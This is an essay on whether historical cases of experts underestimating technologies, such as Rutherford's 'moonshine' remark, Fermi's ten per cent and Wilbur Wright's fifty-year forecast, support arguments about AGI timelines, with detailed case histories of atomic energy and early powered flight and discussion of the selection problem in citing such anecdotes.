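# Historical surprises in technology timelines and the selection problem in citing them

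## The argument from historical surprises and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, either as a date or as probabilities over many dates. AGI timelines have moved a great deal. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Because the date is so unsettled, people who argue about it often cite the history of other technologies, especially cases in which leading experts called something impossible or decades away shortly before somebody did it.

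Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this argument its best-known form in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay as a whole argues that no event short of AGI itself will work like a fire alarm, which lets everyone know that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so that nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for such an event before starting work on AGI safety will start too late.

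History is the second of his five reasons against waiting. He writes that five years before key technologies arrive, they "very often" still seem decades away to the public, to scientists outside the leading project, and even to scientists inside it. His main examples are Wilbur Wright, who said powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he flew, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and ran the first reactor three years later. He later cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

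Yudkowsky's argument concerns how experts arrive at an estimate like "fifty years." Asked when a technology will come, the expert looks for a way to build it, finds none, and turns "I don't see how to do this" into a large round number. The number reflects the expert's state of mind, which feels the same fifty years before success as it does two years before, because the expert sees how to build the technology only near the end. Yudkowsky does not claim that we should expect a technology in two years whenever an expert says fifty. He points out that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

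Yudkowsky gives two further reasons to think that how difficult a technology feels is a poor guide to when it will arrive. First, the arrival date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Second, experts judge by the tools they have now. He estimated that in machine learning, one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. He got the five-year figure by asking around on Twitter, and it sounded about right to him.

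Even a competent expert can be surprised in this way. Someone rolling a die until a six comes up should expect to need six more rolls, on average, before every roll, including the last. Similarly, if a technology depends on an insight that has the same small chance of being found each year, a forecaster can say "about fifty years" every year until it arrives without making a mistake. If the work is instead a series of milestones, a competent forecaster's estimate should shrink as they are passed. Yudkowsky thinks AGI is much more like the die. He says nobody knows how many insights are missing, and nobody will know how many are left after the next breakthrough.

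Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took the same cases to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, but his conclusion is more guarded. When eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, he writes, that is a reason to be sceptical of it, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it", because their track record is not good enough. In an endnote, he concedes that scientists have also announced plenty of technologies as just around the corner that came decades late, in a different form, or never. He claims only that technology "can easily" beat the forecasts, not that it usually does.

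People who came across the anecdotes second-hand did not see the endnote. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an episode of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Its introduction lists some facts from Ord's book that Wiblin found surprising or important. The list includes Fermi and Wright but not the technologies that came late. This is a sensible way to recommend a book, but it is also an example of the selection problem, because examples chosen for being striking do not show how often such things happen.

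### Three claims

Ord's "easily" could mean that early arrival is possible or that it is fairly likely, and the anecdotes support the first reading much better than the second. Yudkowsky's point about states of mind is a separate claim. The argument therefore contains at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The possibility claim is that a technology can arrive much sooner than a named group expected, even when the group includes the leading experts. One sound case is enough to prove it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made only this claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), three years before Yudkowsky's essay. He cited Rutherford's dismissal and then the physicist Leo Szilard's idea for a chain reaction, which by the usual account came the next day. He concluded that an insight can sometimes overturn an authoritative "impossible" within hours, whereas the roboticist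 Rodney Brooks had talked of centuries. Russell added that none of this proves AI will end the world.

The frequency claim is that early surprise is common. Yudkowsky's "very often" is a claim of this kind, and the anecdotes support it only weakly. Supporting the claim requires a base rate, meaning how often something happens across all relevant cases, and a handful of famous cases can't provide one. This is the central point of Aird's (2020) *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, most of whose conclusions he shares. He guessed that they had either searched for failed forecasts or remembered the ones that suited their point. He also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all used the same four cases, probably because they had read one another. Aird argued that such a sample can show that experts sometimes fail, but is little evidence of what is typical.

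The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a decent answer to this in the comments on Aird's post. He argued that even cherry-picked cases carry some weight if there are few cases to pick from. Only so many technologies have mattered as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons, so if both surprised nearly everyone, they already make up a noticeable share of the important ones. The answer works only if someone can list the important technologies without considering which ones surprised people. Kokotajlo admitted he had no principled way to judge importance, though he thought aircraft and nuclear weapons would both make any top hundred.

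Both sides choose their examples selectively. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Writers who think it works list a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, and writers who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

The remaining claim, the insensitivity claim, is that expert pessimism barely changes as a technology's arrival approaches. This is Yudkowsky's careful version of the argument and the most interesting of the three. If it is true, a listener can learn almost nothing about the date from an expert's dismissal, whether or not early surprises are common. It is also the hardest to support with a quotation, because one remark by Wilbur Wright in 1901 cannot show that such remarks stay the same over time. Somebody would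 have to ask the same field the same question repeatedly during the decades before the technology arrived.

AI experts' forecasts have not been steady. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, after which many experts in early 2026 suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" and completely reversed himself two months later. This seems to count against insensitivity, since people whose forecasts change so much within a year are responding to something, but it is harder to say whether they are responding to how far away AGI is. In 2017 Yudkowsky had also allowed that the signs might become so blatant, very shortly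 before the end, that even sober people would venture that AGI was fifteen years away, and then ten.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Suppose every forecast is either "soon" or "far off", and the technology then either arrives soon or does not, which gives four combinations.

| | The technology arrives soon | The technology does not arrive soon, or ever |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: soon** | Correct optimism | Overpromise: fusion power |
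| **Forecast: far off or impossible** | Early surprise: Rutherford, Wright, Fermi | Correct pessimism: those who called flight decades away when it was |

The famous anecdotes are all in the bottom left cell. People are less likely to retell the story of an expert who said "fifty years" and was right, so the bottom right cell looks emptier than it is.

Someone who hears an expert say that AGI is decades away would like to learn from the anecdotes how often such forecasts are wrong. The answer is the share of far-off forecasts, the bottom row, that belongs on the left, and calculating it requires counting the cell on the right. Yudkowsky's sentence, read literally, is instead about the left-hand column, and gives the share of technologies five years from arrival that seemed decades away. The two shares can be very different. Nearly every technology could look distant five years before it arrives,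 while hardly any of the technologies that look distant are five years off, because so many look distant and stay distant.

The insensitivity claim is that "far off" is about as common in the left column as in the right, so hearing it does not help anyone tell which column they are in. Cases from a single cell cannot settle this comparison, however many there are.

Critics usually reply with overpromises, and fusion is their favourite example. An overpromise is a forecast that a technology will arrive by a certain date, when in fact it does not. Many such forecasts count against the conclusion, drawn from Wright and Fermi, that technology tends to come early. But they are evidence about optimists, and a long record of missed forecasts on fusion does not show that people who say a technology is decades away can be trusted.

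The table is crude. Somebody has to decide how many years count as "soon", and the answer for a wartime bomb programme may not suit AGI. Some forecasts also fit neither row. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters said the event could come tomorrow or in decades, whether it was actually a day or decades away. Knowing that a technology is coming is also different from knowing when. Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, but he could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They call the first kind of judgment an easy call and the second a hard one, and they decline to make the hard one for AI.

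### Surprise to whom

A technology's arrival may surprise its inventor, the inner circle (the few people who know the leading project's results at first hand), other scientists in the field, or only the public. Yudkowsky's sentence about technologies that seem decades away covers nearly all of these groups, but the quality of the evidence for their surprise differs greatly from group to group.

Wright's remark, if he made it as he later told it, is the most impressive sort of case, because an inventor misjudged his own prospects. Fermi's case is less clear, because he moved into the group with inside knowledge. Yudkowsky grants that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it impossible or remote, since by then he had full access to the project's work and could see how to do it. The insensitivity claim can therefore hold for insiders only until the last stretch before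 the event, and Yudkowsky himself allows that confident predictions of timing are sometimes possible one or two years ahead.

The public's surprise at the atomic bomb is weaker evidence still, because it may reflect secrecy rather than bad forecasting. Most of the world did learn about the weapon from the headlines about Hiroshima, as Yudkowsky says, but governments had gone to great lengths to keep it secret. Aird points out that most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, did not know its purpose, and that Harry Truman heard about it only on becoming president. He also thinks the informed group was somewhat larger than Yudkowsky's account suggests, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes of their own. Aird knew of no clear evidence on whether everyone else would have called such a weapon impossible or distant if asked.

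How far this applies to AGI depends on who will be in a position to know. Aird wrote in 2020 that AI research was, if anything, worryingly open, and saw this as a reason to be wary of the nuclear comparison. Kokotajlo replied that the comparison depends on how open the research is when the decisive advances begin, not on how open it was in 2020. He thought it quite likely that the research would be closed by then, in which case only insiders would have warning, unless progress was slow enough for outsiders to see it coming by extrapolating the trends.

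Even without secrecy, listeners can end up more surprised than the expert they listened to. Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when pressed for a figure he said ten per cent, which is much higher than most people would take "remote" to mean. Another commenter on Aird's post argued that in practice this is hardly better than a wrong forecast, because if experts who privately believe ten per cent have reasons to say "remote" in public, nobody can learn from them whether AGI is close. Aird replied that one can always ask for the number, as somebody did with Fermi, but conceded that experts often have good reasons not to give one for AGI.

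## Case history: atomic energy from Rutherford's dismissal to Fermi's reactor

Accounts of this case usually begin with Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking moonshine. That autumn Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, thought of a way to get it, and in 1934 he applied for a patent. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium atoms can split. Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and put the chance at ten per cent. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of a rare kind of uranium. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago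 on 2 December 1942, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, a little under twelve years after Rutherford spoke.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, the dense core of an atom, into two medium-sized ones. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, explains that medium-sized nuclei hold together most tightly, so splitting a very heavy one releases energy. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions.

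That is still a tiny amount of energy from one atom. It becomes useful because a neutron, a particle with no electric charge, sets off the split, and the split releases two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction grows by itself. The physicist Edward Teller calculated in an interview for Web of Stories that, with two neutrons each time, ten steps give a thousand neutrons and twenty give a million. A reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate instead of letting it grow as a bomb does.

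### What Rutherford dismissed

The press printed Rutherford's remark in several forms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of expectations for atomic energy before and just after fission was discovered, quotes an American version in which he spoke of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London *Times* left out this qualification but made clear that he was discussing one particular process, which he called "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". *Nature*, five days after the talk, called such hopes "the merest moonshine" in a sentence with neither qualification. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, prints the two British versions together.

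John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had demonstrated the process in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. They accelerated protons, the positively charged particles in nuclei, and fired them at lithium, splitting its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each successful hit released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton had carried, and one newspaper promised the end of manual labour. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. About one proton in seventeen would have had to hit for the energy released to match the energy used.

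Rutherford was therefore right about the reactions he was discussing. Europhysics News (2011) also says that his remark holds for single reactions and fails only for a chain reaction. Yudkowsky's essay describes Rutherford as dismissing net energy from atomic fission, but nobody had discovered fission in 1933, and Rutherford died in 1937 without hearing of it.

Rutherford had been expressing similar doubts for a long time. In 1914 he told an American audience that the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's new novel did not seem at all promising. In 1922 he assured a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept soundly at night, because if atoms could disintegrate in this way the planet would have exploded long ago. The first reactor was then still 20 years away, and it had been 28 years away in 1914, so people who called atomic power distant in those years had a good case. Writers quote his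 1933 remark because it came closest to the event, so the selection problem arises even among one man's opinions.

In private, and later in public, Rutherford was more open than the quotation suggests. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, at a Royal Society function and told him that experiments on nuclei might some day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was small talk or a real hunch, though Hankey took it for a hunch. In January 1936 Rutherford told a lecture audience that slow neutrons, which were remarkably good at transforming nuclei, opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy, and a fission chain reaction is one such way.

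The historian John Jenkin went much further. In a paper quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, he argued that Rutherford's later negative statements were a deliberate policy, meant to disguise and postpone a terrible weapon he foresaw. If so, Rutherford was not a mistaken expert, and the lesson would be that experts sometimes mislead the public on purpose. The approach to Hankey fits this reading, as does a 1916 talk in which Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace.

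Other evidence does not fit well with the claim that Rutherford hid the importance of neutrons. He had little reason to pretend in his private letter to Smithells, although it may be earlier than the period Jenkin had in mind. He also named neutrons in a public lecture and let *Nature* print it, which he would hardly have done if he were hiding their importance. A commenter on the blog post also doubted that an ambitious scientist would suppress a discovery of this size. Jenkin has good support for the milder claim that Rutherford knew neutrons might change things, but the concealment is much harder to believe.

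### What Szilard thought of

Richard Rhodes opens his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) with Szilard waiting at a London traffic light on 12 September 1933, the day after Rutherford's speech, and seeing how to set up a chain reaction as he crosses the road. Szilard himself dated the idea no more precisely than to the autumn. In Badash and colleagues' account, he first went to Cambridge and proposed a chain built from charged particles, in which helium nuclei would knock out protons and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and was annoyed, and Szilard later told Teller that he had been thrown out of the office. He turned to neutrons only after that meeting, perhaps because of Rutherford's reaction, which makes it unlikely that the idea came to him the day after the speech.

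The content of Szilard's idea matters more than its date. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study of the Szilard story by the researcher Katja Grace. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that people often misread Szilard's 1934 patent. The patent said, in effect, that a chain reaction is possible if some nuclear reaction takes in one neutron and gives out more than one. Szilard had no evidence that such a reaction existed, and the patent did not describe a fission bomb or a fission reactor.

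The examples Szilard gave would not have worked. In one, carbon absorbs a double neutron and gives out a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single one and gives out a double one, which restarts the cycle. Double neutrons are not stable, and even on paper this chain would continue but not grow. In another, beryllium turns one neutron into two, which would at least multiply them, but that reaction uses up energy. A draft from March 1934 had mentioned uranium and thorium as candidates, but Szilard removed the passage from the final version.

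Wellerstein concludes that physicists who took Szilard for something of a crank in 1934 were reasonable, and that nobody then had good grounds to think the scheme workable. Szilard's early work did prepare him for the news of fission. By the time it came, he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and could see at once which of his ideas to keep.

This weakens Russell's use of the story as a case of a supposed impossibility overturned within hours. Szilard had conceived of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one, and Rutherford's objection stood until two chemists discovered fission by accident more than five years later. The example still supports the claim that such surprises are possible, but the interval should be given as nine years, from Rutherford's speech to Fermi's reactor.

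A better illustration of Yudkowsky's point is Szilard's own loss of faith in the chain reaction. By 1938 he had moved to America, and his main hope was the metal indium. After two weeks of tests in Rochester, he found an ordinary explanation for its odd behaviour and gave up. According to *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he then wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the secret patent, asking to withdraw the application because he could not make the process work. His editors date the letter to 21 December 1938, the same month that Hahn and Strassmann were finding barium in their irradiated uranium. Szilard, who believed in the chain reaction more than anyone else, had abandoned it within weeks of the discovery that made it possible. On 26 January 1939 he cabled London to disregard the letter.

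### Forty years of opinion

Badash and colleagues collected what scientists said about atomic energy over four decades and found a long argument about whether it was possible, with famous scientists on both sides. The anecdotes instead give the impression that scientists agreed it was impossible until it was suddenly achieved.

| Date | Who | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The earth is full of explosives, possibly just waiting for a detonator |
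| 1922 | Francis Aston, chemist and physicist | Releasing atomic energy may be humanity's greatest achievement |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | It is inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | It will come, but after travel to the moon |
| 1928 | Robert Millikan, physicist | The elements that could release energy are too scarce to matter |
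| 1934 | Albert Einstein, physicist | The effort is fruitless, according to a Pittsburgh headline |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Not with charged particles, but yes if neutrons can release more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot, physicist | Scientists will learn to produce explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The goal seems more remote as knowledge advances |
| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | Possible, but unattainable in practice |

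The closest thing to a poll came after Rutherford's speech, when an Associated Press reporter chose five American scientists and asked them about his view. The physicist Isidor Rabi and the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind agreed with him, but the other two did not. H. H. Sheldon of New York University did not believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but thought it "purely a matter of marksmanship".

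The same history also contains many hopes that failed. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether small disks of radium would soon light bicycles. By 1903 newspapers were saying that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world at thirty miles an hour. Radium does contain energy on that scale, but it releases it over many centuries, and nobody could speed up the process. The chemist William Ramsay also warned in 1911 that radium was extremely scarce. It was used in watch dials and cancer treatment but never powered a vehicle or heated a house. Most of these promises had no date, so they are not strictly overpromises, but they were still unfulfilled thirty-five years after 1903.

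The optimists were right that usable atomic energy would come, but they did not know how. According to Badash and colleagues, the hopeful forecasts all rested on making known processes more efficient, and nobody anticipated a new phenomenon like fission. Aston was thinking of turning hydrogen into helium, which fusion engineers are still pursuing. Physicists had only seen nuclei lose small pieces, at most a helium nucleus, and did not believe a large piece could break off. The chemist Ida Noddack is usually cited as an exception. Physicists already had measurements showing that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934, but thought they were making elements heavier than uranium.

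The process behind a chain reaction is simple to understand once one knows about fission. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* remarks that this simplicity makes Rutherford's dismissal look naive today. When Frisch explained fission to Bohr in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and called himself and his colleagues fools for not having seen it.

Expert opinion seems to have become slightly less hopeful during the 1930s, when it should have become more hopeful if it was a good guide to when atomic energy would arrive. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wondered in 1920 whether people would one day learn to release the energy in atoms, but in 1935 he wrote that its practical use could be no more than "a dream for idle moments". Bohr's remark came less than three years before the discovery of fission and less than seven before the reactor. He was at the centre of the field, was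 talking about the prospect in general rather than one machine, and said that progress was making it look worse. He is therefore a better example than Rutherford of an expert misled by his own sense of difficulty.

This evidence supports the insensitivity claim, but it has limits. Badash and colleagues collected statements from speeches, letters and newspapers, so they would have missed people who thought the question too silly to discuss. Nobody asked the same group the same question every few years, and Eddington is only one person. Vernadsky has perhaps the best record in the table, but his forecast didn't help with the date.

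### Fermi's ten per cent

The ten per cent figure comes from Szilard's recollections, which his editors published in 1968, almost thirty years after the conversation. Around the start of February 1939, Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that work on neutrons from fission should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Rabi reported back that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission releases neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made". When Rabi pressed him for a figure, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

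Fermi's "Nuts!" was therefore a reply to a proposal for censorship. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead has Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions were "the real deal" and Fermi answering "Nuts!" It also skips the five years between Szilard's street crossing in 1933 and this exchange, including the discovery of fission. This makes a neater story, in which a great physicist dismisses the idea of a chain reaction.

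Yudkowsky writes that Fermi expressed 90 per cent confidence that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's words leave it unclear whether his ten per cent referred to the neutrons or to the chain reaction, but Yudkowsky's figure holds either way, because a chain reaction requires neutrons and so can be no more likely than they are. The inference fails only if the three men were discussing bombs, as Rabi's answer might suggest, since Fermi could then have thought a reactor much more likely than a weapon. That reading fits Fermi's words less well.

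The arithmetic is correct, but "three years before he built it" makes the opinion sound more settled than it was. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) records that on 24 February a news agency quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. On 3 March Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn saw the neutrons, and by the middle of the month Fermi's own experiment had found them. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.) The ten per cent was an opinion about something nobody had yet measured, and Fermi held it for a few weeks. He was still far from convinced after that, since he spent the summer in Michigan working on cosmic rays.

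Fermi, who hated secrecy, also gave the number during an argument about it. Szilard thought that being conservative meant playing the possibility down to Fermi, but assuming the worst and taking precautions to himself. The number may therefore not quite match the odds at which Fermi would have bet.

Even taken at face value, Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was not much of a mistake. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events he gives a ten per cent chance will happen, so a single such event cannot show that Fermi was overconfident. He also did not call a chain reaction impossible.

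Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if it was possible at all, was fifty years off, but he acknowledges that he did not keep the citation. Neither Weart nor Badash and colleagues mention such a remark, and it seems inconsistent with Fermi's work in early 1940, when he was measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs to find out whether he could build a reactor with it. The remark should not count as evidence until someone finds the source.

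### What physicists expected after fission

Opinion changed quickly as news of fission spread. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out too, and soon he was talking about power and bombs. Lawrence wrote to colleagues that useful nuclear energy might not be so distant after all. John Dunning, whose group at Columbia confirmed fission on 25 January 1939, wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook that night.

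Badash and colleagues found that physicists still generally saw a bomb as a job for the next generation, unlikely to matter in the coming war. George Thomson in London gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, felt that nobody could make a bomb. Szilard, who was much more worried than most, thought one would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to go by boat, and he did not expect nuclear power to pay.

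They had a good reason for this. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, splits readily with slow neutrons, and separating it from the rest is very hard. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April 1939 that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He meant that it would not happen, but he was not far off about the effort required, since the Americans eventually spent two billion dollars. As Weart points out, the French physicists who put a bomb many years away were entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons.

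Frisch and Peierls changed the estimate by asking how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. They calculated a few kilograms, and reckoned that five kilograms would match several thousand tons of dynamite. Even so, around 1941 the American government's advisers thought that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too difficult to justify the effort. A British report reached the opposite conclusion, but the chairman of the American uranium committee did not pass it on. In Wellerstein's account to Grace, the turning point was when a British visitor came to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, that it was right.

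By late 1942 Bush was forecasting that bomb production would begin around the end of 1944 or the start of 1945. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, so he was off by about half a year on a forecast made two and a half years ahead. He had the cost wrong by a factor of five, and Wellerstein calls the accurate date partly a coincidence because the project did not go as Bush had planned. Two and a half years is slightly longer than the one or two years that Yudkowsky allows for confident predictions, but Bush had access to everything and the power to spend the money.

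In Yudkowsky's terms, atomic energy behaved like a die until December 1938 and like a series of milestones afterwards. Before fission was discovered, nobody knew what the one missing discovery was, and leading scientists' forecasts drifted with no relation to the date. Afterwards, physicists could list the open questions: whether fission releases neutrons, how many, what would slow them down, and how much uranium-235 would be enough. Each answer changed the estimates of those who heard it, so insensitivity describes only the first period well. Applying the case to AGI requires deciding which period AI is in, and the history of physics cannot settle that. In a later study of the bomb's development, Ord (2022) cautions that such a process depends partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice. He compares this history to another traveller's account of a nearby land.

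### How secrecy produced the surprise

Newspapers reported fission openly in 1939. The Washington *Evening Star* put it on the front page on 28 January. In May, William Laurence of the *New York Times* told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles wide, a wild exaggeration. At the end of the year, the *Times* called fission the greatest discovery of 1939. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable.

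Szilard tried from the start to stop physicists from publishing their results, and for a while he nearly succeeded. Fermi gave way to the majority and agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Britain and Denmark were willing to cooperate, but Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and a mistaken news release had convinced them that the Americans had already published. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. In Weart's account, that paper prompted physicists in both Britain and Germany to write to their governments, so the failure of Szilard's scheme helped start the programmes he feared.

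The second attempt to keep fission research secret worked. In the middle of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. By then Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, working in New York, had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. They kept the figure to themselves at the request of the head of their department. German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon in favour of heavy hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Soviet physicists at first did not seriously consider carbon either. Secrecy therefore misled rival experts as well as newspaper readers. Even an excellent forecaster among Berlin's nuclear physicists in 1942 could have thought a reactor further off than it was, because Fermi and Anderson had not published their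 measurement.

Voluntary censorship became government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. The American public had read about uranium bombs in 1939 but heard almost nothing more about them until the bombing of Hiroshima.

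## Case history: powered flight before December 1903

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and from 1900 they spent part of each year testing gliders on the coast of North Carolina. In August 1901, on the way home from their second season, Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for a very long time. Less than twenty-eight months later, on 17 December 1903, the brothers made four flights in a powered aeroplane, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Writers usually give Wilbur's forecast as fifty years, but every version of the remark dates from 1908 or later, and the versions differ.

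### What Wilbur said on the way home

The fifty-year figure comes from a speech Wilbur Wright gave at an Aéro-Club de France banquet in Paris on 5 November 1908. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reprints the speech, in which he confessed to having told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". He said this proof of his "inability as a prophet" had shocked him so much that he had avoided making predictions ever since.

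In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), a New Year's Day letter to the engineer who had encouraged the brothers from the start, Wilbur held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later the French aviator Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Wilbur could have objected that Farman's flight was neither independent nor a full solution, but it still counted against his forecast. His figure of fifty years may not be exact, because he gave it while joking at his own expense at a dinner in Paris.

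Wilbur later gave another version, which *Flying* magazine dates to about a decade after the event. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him as recalling a prediction that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901 and Orville had just turned 30, so this is roughly equivalent to fifty years.

Orville remembered a much larger figure. *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943), a biography that Orville authorised and checked, has Wilbur declare that man would not fly within a thousand years. Kelly gave the remark without quotation marks, but later writers added them, and *Time* reworded it into a new direct quotation beginning "Don't think men will fly".

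The brothers' papers from 1901 are gloomy but contain no such forecast. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), written on 22 August, the day he got home, Wilbur said that a return in October was very doubtful and that the glider had contradicted their theories about turning. Their sister Katharine told their father that the boys said little about flying and talked only about how disagreeable one of their guests had been.

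Wilbur probably did make a very pessimistic remark, since both brothers remembered one and the letter is consistent with it. The number is much less certain. A man who has succeeded has some reason to exaggerate his earlier doubts, and memories of old forecasts can shift once the outcome is known. There is also survivorship bias, because an experimenter who despaired in 1901 and then gave up had no similar occasion to recall it in public.

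### Too little lift

Wilbur's despair came from a problem with calculating lift. Experimenters calculated a wing's lift by multiplying together the square of the air speed, the wing's area, a constant for the pressure of moving air, and a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took their coefficients from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who had died in a crash in 1896.

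Edward Huffaker, an experimenter staying at the camp, recorded one of these calculations in his diary for August 1901. The test was in a wind of 28 miles an hour, with 300 square feet of wing at an angle of six degrees. Lilienthal's tables gave a lift of 810 pounds, but the actual lift was 240. The calculated figure for a flat board was 244, so the curved wing seemed to produce no more lift than a flat one.

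The exact ratio is doubtful. Wilbur complained in his letter to Chanute of 18 October 1901 that Huffaker left stopwatches and anemometers uncovered on drifting sand, and that his measurements always came out too favourable. But the shortfall was real, and the brothers had seen it the year before. For 1901 they had enlarged the wings from 165 to 290 square feet and curved them more deeply, to match the shape Lilienthal had used for his tables. In Kelly's account, the new glider needed a steeper slope than the old one.

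The Wrights' control system was also failing. They steered by twisting, or "warping", the wings so that the low wing met the air at a greater angle and rose. Sometimes it sank instead, because the greater angle also increased its air resistance and slowed it. After two seasons, the brothers had found that the published figures were unreliable and that their own control system was incomplete.

Octave Chanute, who had watched some of these glides, drew a much more cheerful conclusion. In his letter to Wilbur of 23 August 1901, he called them "quite an achievement" because the wings were larger than any he had dared to use. Chanute was comparing the Wrights with earlier experimenters, while Wilbur was thinking about how far the brothers still had to go.

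### From the wind tunnel to the engine

Chanute urged the brothers to continue and invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers in Chicago on 18 September. Wilbur told them that the best available figures on air pressure seemed to contain serious errors. Orville, back in Dayton, worried that the eminent scientists behind the figures might be right, so he made a small wind tunnel from what looked like an old starch box and spent a day testing Wilbur's claim.

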